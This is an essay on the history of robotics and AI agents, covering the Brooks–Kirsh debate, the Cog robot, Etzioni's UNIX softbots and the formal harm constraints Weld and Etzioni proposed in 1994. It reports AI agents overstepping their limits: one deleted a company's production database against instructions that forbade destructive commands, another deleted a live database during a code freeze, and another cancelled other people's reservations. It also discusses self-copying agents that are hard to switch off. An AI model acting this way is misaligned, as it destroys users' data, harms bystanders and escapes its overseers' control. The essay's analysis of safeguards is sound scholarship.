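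Kirsh conceded to Brooks that walking, juggling and tying shoelaces need no concepts, and that a jigsaw puzzle might not either. A practiced player looks for the corner that distinguishes the right piece from similar ones, and a piece that fits now will not cause trouble later. Kirsh called such activities situation-determined, meaning that the agent can choose its next move from what it senses where it is, and that no move has bad effects it cannot undo.

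Pouring and stirring tea fit this description, but making tea for guests also requires knowing how many people are coming, whether there are enough cups, and how to stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlor. Kirsh thought human life was full of tasks like this, which depend on things the agent can't currently sense. Other examples are predicting what other people will do, following a recipe, taking advice, and preparing for trouble.

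Kirsh's argument about learning could almost have been about Herbert, Brooks's can-collecting robot. Suppose a robot picks up Coke cans, and its hand responds to a red streak and a shiny, rounded surface. Now it has to pick up a coffee cup, which is white and has a handle. The two jobs are much the same to a person, but the robot can't use the similarity because its controller depends on features the cup lacks. The engineer adds a layer for cups, then more layers for other objects, until the system becomes too complicated and somebody redesigns it around what the objects have in common. Kirsh had no objection to this as engineering. His complaint was that the engineer, rather than the robot, had noticed the similarity, and Brooks had made nearly the same complaint about symbolic AI.

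Control raised a similar problem. When one of Brooks's robots failed at something, it fell back on a simpler behavior. A radio repairman whose usual fixes fail can instead reason about how the radio works and guess what else might be wrong. The same symptom can call for different repairs, so no fixed list of responses will cover every case unless the designer has done the reasoning in advance.

Brooks thought that consulting an organized memory took too long for most actions. Kirsh replied that people choose among dozens of words within hundreds of milliseconds whenever they speak. Nobody knew how, but using concepts evidently did not have to be slow. He also suggested that language, by letting people pass on what they learned, could explain why higher mental skills developed so quickly. If so, their late arrival in evolution does not show that they are easy to build.

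### Brooks's reply

In 1997 Brooks published *From earwigs to humans*, whose title echoes Kirsh's, but by then his main reply to Kirsh was a robot. According to Discover's *The Robot That Loves People*, he returned from a sabbatical saying that he had one big project left in him, an android inspired by Commander Data from *Star Trek*. *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), which Brooks wrote with his MIT colleague Lynn Andrea Stein, set out the plan and described the step from mobile robots to a near-humanoid as a "quantum leap". Such a leap was an odd choice for Brooks, whose method was to get each layer working before adding the next.

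The team hoped to restore the gradual approach by having the robot develop like a child. *Alternative Essences of Intelligence* (Brooks, Breazeal and colleagues, 1998) pointed out that infants begin with blurred vision and little separate control of their joints, which keeps their first learning problems small. Each skill makes the next one easier to learn. Adults help by removing distractions and simplifying tasks, so the robot would need enough social ability to make people want to teach it.

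It would also need a human shape. Brooks and Stein took seriously the theory that abstract thought develops from bodily experience, as when people speak of "confronting" a fact. They planned strain gauges for Cog's spine and heat sensors for its motors, so that it could sense its posture and how hard it had been working, and eventually form its own bodily metaphors.

Like the robot insects, Cog would have no central model of the world. In support, Brooks and colleagues cited an experiment in which people copied an arrangement of blocks that the experimenters changed whenever the participants looked away. The participants noticed only the most drastic changes, apparently because they kept looking back at the blocks instead of remembering them. This is good evidence that people store less of a visible scene than they think. But the blocks were in view throughout, so this was the kind of task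 Kirsh had already conceded.

Brooks and Stein did not mention Kirsh, but they had an answer to his point about concepts. Engineers describe a digital circuit in ones and zeros, although the circuit contains only voltages. Similarly, an observer might find it useful to say that a robot "put the red blocks together" before the robot had any symbol for red. Later, the robot would learn to trigger the same internal processes without input from its senses, which would be the start of something like imagination. Kirsh could accept the point about circuits, since he had allowed for concepts without visible symbols. The remaining dispute was whether the ability to use concepts would grow out of sensing and acting, and an experiment with a robot could in principle settle that.

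The plan also left more room for symbolic methods than Brooks's earlier statements had. Brooks had denied that he privately favored a hybrid. Two years later, he and Stein expected the higher levels in some of their experiments to be "much more symbolic in nature".

### Promises and dates

Unlike Brooks's forecasts of 1990 and 1991, this one had a schedule. Brooks and Stein described a five-year project, with a chart running from September 1993 to September 1997. The chart begins with eye movements and motion detection, continues through grasping and face recognition, and also includes "proto language", "symbolization" and "imagination". They hedged, writing that they could only scratch the surface and that the main benefits would be "in the striving". They wrote that they were trying at all because, for the first time, there was "plausibly enough computation available".

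Public statements of Cog's goal varied. In 1994, MIT News' *Can a robot teach us how people learn?* described a serious attempt at "something approaching general purpose cognitive abilities". Brooks said he would know the team had succeeded when the graduate students felt bad about switching the robot off. That is a poor test of intelligence, since people can feel bad about switching off a machine with very little intelligence. A year later, Joanna Bryson, who had worked on the robot, wrote on *Joanna's Cog Page* (1995) that the aim was something approaching human intelligence, at least that of a six-month-old. In March 1998, Brooks told MIT News that a robot like Commander Data "probably won't happen in my lifetime", though the dream still drove him.

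### What Cog and Kismet could do

Cog was a torso with a head and two arms. By 1998 it had 21 degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving). It had also learned to direct its eyes at things and had reused that learning to point its arm at them, a small example of one skill helping with the next.

Cog controlled its arms without a model. A separate oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular rhythm, drove each joint and adjusted its timing using feedback from that joint alone. The oscillators were not connected to one another. When Cog held a Slinky between its hands, the pull of the spring synchronized its arms, which otherwise moved independently. The same scheme let Cog turn a crank.

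Kismet was a robot head with a movable face, developed largely by Cynthia Breazeal, one of Brooks's students. The project's final report to its military funder, *Natural Tasking of Robots Based on Human Interaction Cues* (Brooks, 2005), describes how Kismet used the melody of a person's speech to distinguish praise, prohibition, soothing and calls for attention, and responded with a suitable facial expression. It also took turns in a kind of wordless conversation with people who had not met it before. These exchanges became smoother over time, with fewer interruptions, but Brooks attributed this to people picking up the robot's cues and timing their replies to match, which means that much of the social skill was theirs.

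Cog's later abilities are a better argument for having a body. Camera images often don't show where an object ends and a similar-looking background begins. Cog swept its arm through the area, and if the arm hit an object, the object's movement revealed its outline. Cog could then add the object to the set it recognized, and a person could name it. Cog also learned which way particular objects roll when tapped, and used those predictions to make them roll or to avoid making them roll. By 2004, it could learn the steps of a simple task, such as sawing, by watching a person demonstrate it.

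Kirsh could cite some of this as support, because the robot was now keeping records of individual objects and predicting the effects of its actions. Brooks could answer that Cog had acquired these abilities by poking things, as the plan intended. None of it comes close to imagination or even simple language. The report also describes three scenarios that the team had proposed to its funder, but does not list any of them among the results. They were showing a robot how to open the gas tank of a captured vehicle, sending one on a reconnaissance mission through a city, and teaching one to load a truck.

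The project tapered off. The laboratory still used Cog in the year to July 2004, but by then Cog was one of seven robotic platforms, and the laboratory was putting much of its effort into new machines. One of them, a head called Mertz, had the modest goal of running for days without supervision. Several of the students became professors. The reference article *MIT Cog* suggests that the robot's largest effect was to renew interest in social and cognitive skills, which led to today's fields of social robotics and human-robot interaction.

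### How much the outcome proves

The schedule was wrong. The broader forecast was that intelligence would grow out of a body and its interactions. That forecast had no date, and it is harder to judge because Cog fell short for several reasons at once.

Cog's computers were weak. Its first brain was a network of 16-megahertz microcontrollers, and according to Control Engineering's *MIT's Bouncing Baby Robot?*, the team later moved to 200-megahertz PCs. Plausibly, no method could have produced a humanlike mind on such hardware. But defending the idea this way means giving up the claim that 1993 was the time to try it.

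Cog also learned less than the comparison with infants suggests. Brooks and Stein had ruled out neural-network approaches because the gap between neuroscience and computation was still too wide for a system of this scope. The laboratory's *Frequently Asked Questions* page, which dates from 1999 or later, says that Cog had no long-term memory, because none of the research had required it, and "no idea what it did two minutes ago". A child without long-term memory would not develop much either. The object recognition work of 2002 and 2003 partly corrected this, late in the project.

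Money and organization also shaped Cog. The budget for the first version covered only an armless, deaf torso with black-and-white vision. The plan was for students to work on separate projects, some deliberately incompatible, so many of Cog's abilities were never meant to combine into one developing mind.

Given these limits, Cog would probably have failed even if Brooks's idea was right. Its failure is therefore only weak evidence against the idea, though it is stronger evidence against the route as MIT tried it. Brooks and Stein also proposed an experiment that could have been more informative. They planned to show that humanoids acting on immediate sensory data behave more like humans than humanoids built around an elaborate world model do. Neither the 1998 paper nor the final report includes that comparison.

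Kirsh's objection has held up better than Brooks's schedule. The open questions that Brooks and colleagues listed in 1998 included how a robot could use old skills in new contexts and how subsystems with conflicting goals could act coherently. The first is the problem of the can and the cup, still unsolved a decade after Kirsh submitted his paper. The robot insects had succeeded mostly at tasks where the surroundings determine the next move, and even many more successes of that kind would have been little evidence about other tasks. For the same reason, Cog's failure is little evidence about what a robot with vastly more computation and learning could do.

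That caution also applies to a comparison Brooks drew in his January 2026 scorecard, where he reproduced a slide about humanoids from his 1998 talks and called it "pretty much the sales pitch" of today's humanoid companies. The comparison is a fair warning that the pitch can sound convincing for 28 years without coming true, but it can't show that the pitch is still wrong, because the machines have changed. Brooks gives separate reasons for doubting today's machines.

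Asked whether Cog might become too powerful, the MIT Cog Shop joked that the robot was no more likely to take over the world than the film critic Roger Ebert. It added, more seriously, that a robot designed to be as human as possible would have no superhuman abilities, and that Cog had weak arms, poor eyesight and no legs. This was a good argument about Cog, but most of it assumes that a machine can do harm only with its own body.

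## Softbots: agents that act in software instead of a body

A program can do harm with nothing but a command line. Oren Etzioni, one of Brooks's critics, joined the University of Washington in 1991 and that fall began building softbots, programs that could do this. Etzioni recalls in *From AI Methodology to Internet Startup*, the summary of a later talk, that the project was a response to Brooks, who was then advocating behavior-based robots as the only proper basis for AI research.

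Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, granted that AI researchers should study complete agents in real environments, but argued that robotics is "neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research". Operating systems and databases are real environments too, and working with them takes less money, effort and expertise than working with robots. They also avoid many problems that Etzioni considered "thorny but peripheral", such as noisy sensors. He complained that with mobile robots, the mechanics of seeing and moving take attention away from core problems such as planning.

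Brooks would have disagreed that perception is peripheral. He thought the hard part was reducing a cluttered room to a few simple statements, and the designers of UNIX, the operating system Etzioni chose, had already done that work for the softbot. Every file has a name, a size and an owner, and a softbot can list the files without any risk of mistaking a shadow for an object. Its success in UNIX is therefore little evidence that its methods would work in a kitchen.

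Etzioni had a good answer to the charge that a software world is artificial. Nobody had simplified UNIX to suit a softbot, whereas the SRI team painted Shakey's rooms to suit the robot. People logged in and out, renamed files and deleted directories while a softbot worked. A softbot is thus situated, and it can damage files that people depend on.

The reply concerns where to do research, a narrower question than its title suggests. It does not refute Brooks's stronger claim that a system without physical grounding will never become intelligent. A softbot could hardly have refuted that claim in 1993, because people had written most of its knowledge of UNIX by hand.

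### Rodney

*Building Softbots for UNIX*, a report that Etzioni, Lesh and Segal began circulating in November 1992, describes a softbot called Rodney, presumably after Rodney Brooks. Its effectors were commands that change something, such as *mv*, which moves or renames a file. Its sensors were commands that return information, such as *ls*, which lists a directory's files. A user could ask Rodney to display any new bulletin board post containing the word "bicycle", or to keep every file in a shared directory readable by a group. It could also wait until midnight and compress all files over ten megabytes that nobody had changed for more than a week.

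Rodney was closer in design to Shakey than to Brooks's robots. It had explicit goals, a planner and a central store of beliefs. Etzioni and colleagues contrasted it with a "Brooksian Creature", which in their view only follows built-in instincts. But Shakey's planner, STRIPS, had relied on a complete and correct model of a few rooms. A softbot could not rely on such a model, because no agent can know the name of every file on every machine it can reach, and what it does know soon goes out of date.

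The group therefore changed the language the planner uses to describe the world. In the new language, a statement can be true, false or *unknown*, and each command's description separates the changes the command causes from the facts it reveals. For example, the word-count command *wc* changes nothing, but its output gives Rodney the file's length.

Goals also come in different kinds. Rodney may achieve a *satisfy* goal by any means, but for a *find-out* goal it must learn whether something is true without changing it. Suppose a user wants Rodney to find the file named core-dump and delete it. Without this distinction, the planner could satisfy the request by renaming the file paper.tex to core-dump and then deleting the paper. A third kind, *hands-off*, forbids any change to a fact, so a user could use it to prevent Rodney from deleting any files.

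Rodney gathers information while it is still planning. Other planners that lack information can prepare for every contingency, or make assumptions and replan when they turn out to be wrong. On each round, Rodney may run one or more steps of its unfinished plan, record the results and continue from there. On an unfamiliar machine, for example, it can list a directory and read the names before choosing where to go next. If a command fails, it returns to its most recent choice and tries an alternative.

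This flexibility had drawbacks. The algorithm that the group adapted for Rodney was provably *complete*, meaning it finds a plan if one exists, and *sound*, meaning its plans achieve their goals if its model is correct. Etzioni and colleagues admitted that running steps partway through planning "plays havoc" with these properties. Mistakes also become more serious, because backtracking over an imagined step wastes only some computing time but cannot recover a file that a real step has erased.

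A separate program, the goal manager, let Rodney respond to events. When someone asked it to print a file, Rodney found out which printer that person preferred and sent the file there. It then checked the printer periodically until the job was done and reported any error or lack of paper. Rodney thus had agency, though in a narrow domain.

### What the group built and what it only imagined

Etzioni and colleagues listed eight properties that distinguish softbots from ordinary scripts and computer viruses. They wrote that their own softbots had only a small but growing subset of these properties and did not say which. The last column below is therefore based on their description of what Rodney does.

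| Property | Meaning | State in the early 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed behavior | Pursues explicit goals that a person sets | Built |
| Planning, execution and error recovery | Combines commands into plans, runs them and handles failures | Built, though recovery consisted of backtracking |
| Declarative knowledge | Stores facts in a form that many tasks can use | Built, with descriptions of more than forty commands |
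| Learning and adaptation | Learns new commands, file locations and users' preferences | Planned |
| Continuous operation | Keeps running, survives and coexists with other agents | Partly built: Rodney could monitor events and maintain conditions indefinitely |
| Natural-language processing | Understands text such as the UNIX manual | Envisaged |
| Communication and cooperation | Works with people and other softbots | Mostly envisaged, though Rodney could send messages to its user |
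| Mobility and cloning | Logs in to another machine, copies itself there and starts the copy | Described as something a UNIX softbot can do, but not demonstrated |

The last property, the ability to copy itself, is dangerous because it can make an agent harder to switch off. Etzioni and colleagues presented it as an advantage over hardware, which cannot copy itself. Cog's builders could switch it off more easily because it had one body in one laboratory.

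*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes Rodney's larger-scale successor, the Internet Softbot, which could transfer files, send mail, log in to remote machines and query online directories. To find a researcher's email address, it might first need the person's workplace, so it would search bibliographies for a technical report that named the institution. If it could not find a graduate student's telephone number, it looked up the student's office-mates, because its knowledge base included a rule that office-mates share a telephone.

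The softbot treated a request as a clue to what the person wanted. If someone asked it to send the budget memos to Mitchell at Carnegie Mellon University, it looked up every Mitchell there and, if there were several, asked which one the person meant. If the request left out the university, the softbot estimated that searching the whole internet would take too much work and asked for more information. It was therefore more useful than a script, but the person giving the order no longer knew which commands would run.

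### A First Law for software agents

Etzioni and Weld thought the greatest danger lay in the softbot's "very ability to plan". A sound planner guarantees that its plan will reach the goal, but many plans may do so, each with different side effects. In their example, a softbot told to bring disk use below 90 percent succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents that nobody has copied to tape.

In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) tried to turn Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being into something a planner could check. They remarked that "The First Law of Agenthood" might be a better title, since robotics had come to mean mainly movement and low-level control. They proposed two kinds of constraint, but they described the paper as a call to arms and did not claim to have found the right definition of harm.

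The first, *dont-disturb*, names a condition that the agent must never make false. To protect files without a backup, a user would write:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

For every *f*, either *f* is on tape or *f* still exists as a file. Let *W*₀ describe the world at the start and *W*ⱼ the world after the plan's *j*-th action. Let *C* be the condition and θ a choice of particular objects for its variables. A plan of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for every *j* from 1 to *n* and every θ,

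if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ⱼ ⊨ *C*θ

where ⊨ means "logically implies". Whatever instances of the condition held at the start must hold after every action.

The definition compares each later state with the first one. If a user wants all of Gore's files to be unreadable by others and one is already readable, the agent doesn't have to fix it but must not expose any more. Because the constraints only forbid new violations, they can never contradict one another. Ordinary constraints require a condition to be true, and no general procedure can always determine whether they are consistent.

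Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each constraint and computes the conditions under which the effect would violate that constraint. For example, deleting paper.tex makes "paper.tex is a file" false. This violates the tape constraint only if paper.tex is not on tape, so the planner computes the condition ¬written.to.tape(paper.tex). It can then respond in four ways.

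| Response | When it is available | In the disk-space case |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start, so the action does no new harm | Unavailable, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect occurs only under some condition, and the planner can make that condition false first | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | The planner can arrange for the violating circumstance not to hold after the action | Copy paper.tex to tape, then delete it |
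| Refuse | Always | Leave the deletion out and look for another way to free space |

Moving a file may overwrite a second file if the new name is already in use. A planner confronts this threat by first making sure the name is free, so that the overwriting never happens. In the disk-space case, the planner evades the threat. The file still disappears, but the tape copy makes its disappearance acceptable. If every way of freeing space would violate the dont-disturb constraint, the agent must refuse the user's request, because the constraint outranks a direct order.

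The second kind of constraint, *restore*, is weaker. It lets the agent make a mess as long as it cleans up. For a goal *G*, a plan satisfies restore(*C*) if, for every θ,

if *W*₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then *W*ₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ

A restore constraint applies only to the final state *W*ₙ, and the user's goal takes priority over it. An agent with the constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) may uncompress a file to print it, but should compress it again afterward. The planner first works out how to achieve the goal, then adds cleanup steps, abandoning any that prove impossible. It can therefore settle early on a method that leaves changes it can't undo, even when another method would have avoided them. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they examined, which they attributed to most actions in software and kitchens being reversible.

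Checking whether an action is safe takes little computation. The time per check grows with the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraints. The time needed to find a plan is harder to predict, because ruling out some plans can speed up the search or force it to go much deeper, possibly without end.

### Why not a safe reflex?

Weld and Etzioni considered several alternatives. A utility function, which assigns a value to each state of the world, would let an agent trade one harm against another. But the planner would then have to find the best plan instead of any acceptable one, which might require examining every possible plan. Proving that each action is harmless would also take too long.

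They expected researchers closer to Brooks to suggest that careful engineering of a reactive agent's interactions with its surroundings could make it safe without deliberation. They replied that the engineer would have to do this separately for each goal, and a general-purpose agent has many. People also disagree about what counts as harm, so the engineer would have to rebuild the agent for each user.

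Brooks's robot Allen is a partial counterexample to the first point. It stopped in front of obstacles by the same reflex wherever it was going. This worked because collisions are nearly always bad and sonar can detect an obstacle directly. Deleting a file can be harmless or disastrous, depending on whether a copy exists and whether anyone wants the file, and a softbot can't tell which from the command alone. An engineer could still add a reflex that blocks the deletion of any file without a backup, but that reflex couldn't work out that copying the file to tape would allow the task to continue. To find that solution, the agent needs some way to reason about what its actions would change.

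Like STRIPS, Weld and Etzioni's own method assumes that the agent starts with a complete and correct model of the world and that only the agent changes that world. It also requires that actions be indivisible and that their effects be fully predictable and all listed by the designer. Rodney's designers had given up the first two assumptions because UNIX does not meet them.

In a shared computer system, this mismatch could defeat the tape constraint. Suppose a colleague saves a new document after the softbot has recorded the initial state. No instance of the constraint protects that document, because it did not exist at the start, and the planner could disavow its deletion on the same ground. The assumption that only the agent changes anything excludes this case in theory, but it would be common on a busy machine.

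Weld and Etzioni listed weakening these assumptions as the most important open problem. They also wanted agents to be thrifty with resources and *vigilant*, meaning that the agents would stop people from harming themselves, as when a computer asks whether the user really wants to delete all files. They expected people to find vigilance extremely annoying. A vigilant agent might also neglect useful work to keep checking for dangers. In their article on the Internet Softbot that year, they described their safety ideas as "preliminary and as yet unimplemented", so the softbot could act on the internet without the protection they thought it needed.

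### A deleted database in 2026

On April 24, 2026, the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Jer Crane, the company's founder, described the event in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. One call to the company's cloud provider, Railway, erased the database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

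According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that its credentials did not match. It then used an access token with broad permissions to delete the production database. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent's instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

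When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed instead of verifying and had not understood how Railway's storage volumes behave across environments. A language model's account of its own mistake is not a reliable record of what caused it, though press reports called this one a confession. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane put more weight on the surrounding systems. Railway allowed a single call to erase a volume without confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data.

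Many outlets covered the deletion, but they relied heavily on Crane's account. The lasting damage is also unclear. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports the loss of months of data and a 30-hour outage. A weaker source, ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026), adds that Railway's chief executive helped restore data. Fortune (2025) reported a similar incident earlier, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, wiping data on more than 1,200 executives.

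The setting is close to the one Weld and Etzioni described, including the missing backup, but their method might not have saved PocketOS. Suppose its planner had a rule against deleting any volume unless a copy would survive. The planner checks the rule against a list of what each command changes. If that list wrongly limited the deletion's effects to the staging environment, the check would find no violation. It would also find none if the planner's model recorded that backups existed but not that deleting the volume would delete them too. Copying a file to tape was a good safeguard in 1994 partly because deleting the file from disk did not affect the tape.

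Rodney's language might have helped more, because it lets the planner treat a fact as unknown and run a command to find out. But this works only for facts someone thought to include. Rodney's designers treated a failed command as a sign that the softbot's model was wrong, but the command at PocketOS succeeded, so it would not have given that sign.

Other recent cases resemble the disk-space example more closely. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes an agent that got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. Nothing suggests that the agent misunderstood what the cancellations would do. It found a plan that achieved the goal by harming other people, which is the danger Weld and Etzioni attributed to planning itself.

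The softbot researchers thus anticipated the setting and the kind of harm. They expected agents to work through ordinary commands, with access to things their users needed, and to do damage while carrying out legitimate orders. They also expected a capable softbot to need strong language abilities, because so much information about computers is in manuals and other text.

They did not anticipate the learned language models that would supply those abilities. They listed language as one ability to add to an agent that already had goals and a planner. In the agents of 2026, the language model came first, and developers then gave it commands to run. It can try commands that nobody has described to it in logic, so it isn't limited to Rodney's forty or so. But it also lacks a separate planner that must test every action against a constraint. Weld and Etzioni's prohibitions limited which plans the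 program could produce, whereas the prohibition at PocketOS was text that the model received along with its other instructions and did not follow.

The 1994 paper warned that society would reject autonomous agents without some credible means of making them safe. This forecast has held up poorly so far. PocketOS was using an agent that could reach its production data, and Railway was promoting such agents to its customers.

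### What Etzioni came to think about the risk

Etzioni later became a prominent skeptic of the idea that AI threatens human survival. In 2014, according to UW CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that the popular dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Expecting AI to act for its own purposes, he wrote, was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He also gave as a reason for calm that programs could not yet pass fourth-grade science tests, but they now can.

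This does not contradict his 1994 paper, because the disk-cleaning softbot has no purposes of its own. But it leaves out the earlier paper's correct point that an agent can do serious damage while pursuing exactly the goal someone gave it. Unlike a calculator, a softbot chooses intermediate steps that its user never considered.

In 2016 Etzioni surveyed AI researchers and argued that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat. A reply in MIT Technology Review, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that a survey of opinions did not address the main argument for concern. Etzioni still supported oversight of AI. That year he and his father, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, proposed "AI guardians" to keep other AI systems within laws and ethical norms, according to UW CSE's *We need "AI guardians" that adhere to human law and values*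 (2016).

By 2026 Etzioni's main concern was what agents can access. That summer, several organizations disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems. In *Murphy's Law of AI* (2026), Etzioni called the break-ins entirely predictable. He argued that better alignment would not prevent the next one and that developers should limit what an agent can access. The same month, in *Become a power user* (2026), he advised ordinary users, among other things, to decide once what AI may never do on their behalf. Such a rule is close to a dont-disturb constraint in plain English.

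In October he debated the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who takes a much darker view of AI. They disagreed over whether one of the summer's incidents, at OpenAI, was due to rogue AI or human error. But as Etzioni (2026) reports in *Where I agree with AI ‘doomer’ Max Tegmark*, both thought that corporate self-regulation would not work and that AI systems should get only the access they need.

The deletion at PocketOS supports that advice, since a token limited to the staging environment could not have erased the production database. The advice is harder to apply in Etzioni's example. An agent that frees disk space needs permission to delete files, and that permission may cover irreplaceable files as well as temporary ones. Someone still has to specify which files matter, or keep copies where the agent cannot reach them.

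## Roomba, rovers and robot cars: how the dispute was settled

By 1994, many roboticists had stopped choosing between planning and reacting and were building both into the same robot. They did this because purely reactive robots had stopped getting much better and several groups had found a way to add a planner without making the robot wait for it, not because of any single experiment.

Gat, who built such robots at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, thought the subsumption architecture had reached a "capability ceiling" with Herbert, the robot that collected soda cans. He cited Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture and complained in 1991 that it was not modular enough. Because higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, a small change to a low layer could require redesigning the whole controller. They also found that very similar states of the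 world could mean different things in different contexts, which is a problem for a robot like Herbert, whose parts coordinated only through the state of the world.

One early alternative was Tooth, a 30-centimeter robot from 1989 that picked up styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb. Its higher layers sent advice to the lower ones instead of replacing their messages. Gat reports that Tooth and a later outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. He admits that Herbert had a harder job, so the comparison is weaker evidence about the two designs than the numbers suggest. Nobody could give Tooth or Rocky III a different task without rewriting the program, which was a serious drawback.

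Around 1991, three groups working more or less independently arrived at the same solution. Jon Connell, who had programmed Herbert, led one of them.

### Alfred looks for the coffee

The solution was the *three-layer architecture*, in which three programs run at the same time. A *controller* connects sensors to motors in fast loops. A *sequencer* decides which of those loops to run next. A *deliberator* does slow work such as planning. *Integrating Planning and Reacting in a Heterogeneous Asynchronous Architecture* (1992) describes Gat's own system, which could plan slowly because the controller kept the robot out of trouble in the meantime.

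Gat explained the division in terms of memory. Any information a robot stores can become false, and predictions are especially likely to. But a robot that stores nothing will lose track of a wall as soon as a sonar pulse glances off it and fails to return. In his scheme, the controller stores almost nothing, the sequencer keeps a record of what has happened so far, and only the deliberator makes predictions.

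His example is Alfred, a cylindrical robot a foot across with twelve sonars and a Macintosh laptop on top. At a 1993 robot contest, Alfred had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. It had an accurate map of the maze but not its own location on the map.

The sequencer first switched on a wall-finding behavior. The controller turned Alfred toward its shortest sonar reading and drove until something blocked the way. The obstacle might have been a box, so the sequencer had Alfred follow it for two meters to check that it was a wall. A sonar on that side kept the robot at the right distance. If the reading suddenly jumped, as it would at an open door, the controller ignored it and returned to the last good heading. After two meters without a good reading, it stopped.

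Each time Alfred turned a corner, the sequencer added the turn to a list, and the deliberator compared the list with the shapes of the walls on the map. When only one place fit, the deliberator had located the robot. It then planned paths to the places where the coffeepot might be, and the sequencer took the robot to them one after another and then to the delivery point. Throughout, a safety routine in the controller slowed or stopped the robot near obstacles.

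Alfred was the only robot to finish the event, and one person had written its contest code in three days. It could not detect a coffeepot, so people had to tell it when one was nearby. The deliberator used exhaustive search, which worked because the maze was small. Gat called this layer "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI. He thought that was the beauty of the design, because a sequencer that handles surprises lets a robot work with a very simple planner.

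The arrangement looks much like Shakey's, which also had low-level loops, a planner and a program that monitored plans. The main differences are that Alfred's layers ran simultaneously and that its sequencer, not its planner, was in charge. The symbolic camp could therefore say that the field had returned to its design, while Brooks's camp could say that the field had reversed that design's order of control.

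Brooks wrongly forecast that putting a planner on top of a reactive layer would bring only a small gain. Hexmoor and Kortenkamp saw a consensus emerging in the mid-1990s that robots needed both, and by 1998 Gat was calling the three-layer design the de facto standard. Müller cites a standard AI textbook, by Russell and Norvig, on why commercial robots rarely used pure subsumption. Such robots failed when they had to combine sensor data over time, their tasks were hard to change, and their finished programs were hard to understand. But Seabra Lopes and Connell (2001), in *Semisentient Robots*, judged that attempts to unite the two traditions had met "limited success", because the robots still could not reason flexibly about new situations.

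### Maps that can be wrong

Alfred's builders gave it a map, but a robot in an ordinary building usually has to make its own. Shakey's model was a list of statements with no record of how certain each one was, so one bad observation could leave the model wrong until something corrected it. Probabilistic mapping, which Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University helped to start in the 1980s, deals with this by recording how confident the robot should be in what the map contains.

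In Moravec's *occupancy grid*, the map is a sheet of small squares, each with a probability that something solid is there. Every sonar reading changes the odds for the squares it bears on:

new odds = old odds × P(reading | occupied) / P(reading | empty)

Suppose the odds that a square is occupied start at 1 to 1, and the robot gets an echo that is three times as likely if the square is occupied. The odds become 3 to 1, a probability of 75 percent. A second such echo makes them 9 to 1, or 90 percent. If the next pulse doesn't return, which is three times as likely when the square is empty, the odds drop back to 3 to 1, so a wall is still more likely than not.

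The rule assumes that errors in different readings are independent. A robot that stands still and receives the same misleading echo a hundred times will calculate that something false is nearly certain, so it needs to take readings from several places. It also has to know where those places are, but its wheels slip, which makes the distance measured from them unreliable. A common remedy is to keep many guesses about the robot's position. The program moves every guess by the measured distance, plus some random error, and then keeps the guesses that best fit the latest readings. The hardest version of the problem is working out the map and the position together, since each depends on the other. Seabra Lopes and Connell credit Sebastian Thrun, then at Carnegie Mellon, with developing Moravec's grids into an elaborate system that did both.

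Brooks was right that a stored model becomes outdated, and the new robots adopted part of his solution, which was to sense the world often. But they used what they sensed to correct a model, whereas he had wanted to do without one. Their maps also contained much less than Shakey's model did. A grid can show that something solid is in the middle of the room without showing that it is a chair.

### A rover, a vacuum cleaner and a car

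In *Fast, Cheap and Out of Control*, Brooks and Flynn (1989) proposed exploring the solar system with large numbers of mass-produced autonomous robots weighing 1 to 2 kilograms each. They argued that long planning makes a space mission expensive, which makes failure more catastrophic, and that the usual response is still more planning. The idea attracted publicity, including a feature in *Science*, Waldrop's *Fast, Cheap, and Out of Control* (1990), whose subtitle said that swarms of "gnat robots" would also mow people's lawns.

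NASA sent one robot, Sojourner, which weighed about 10 kilograms and landed on Mars on July 4, 1997. Operators on Earth sent it commands and waypoints, and it could avoid hazards on the way. Mishkin, Morrison and colleagues (1998) report in *Experiences with operations and autonomy of the Mars Pathfinder Microrover* that it met all its primary and extended objectives within 30 Martian days.

One of Sojourner's maneuvers illustrates Brooks's claim that the world is its own best model. The operators gave the rover the coordinates of a rock named Souffle and told it to find a rock there with the laser sensor it normally used to avoid obstacles. Brian Wilcox, a NASA engineer, told Energy Daily that wheel slippage and gyroscope drift should have left the rover more than 30 centimeters off. It parked within 4 centimeters of the intended spot because it could sense the rock.

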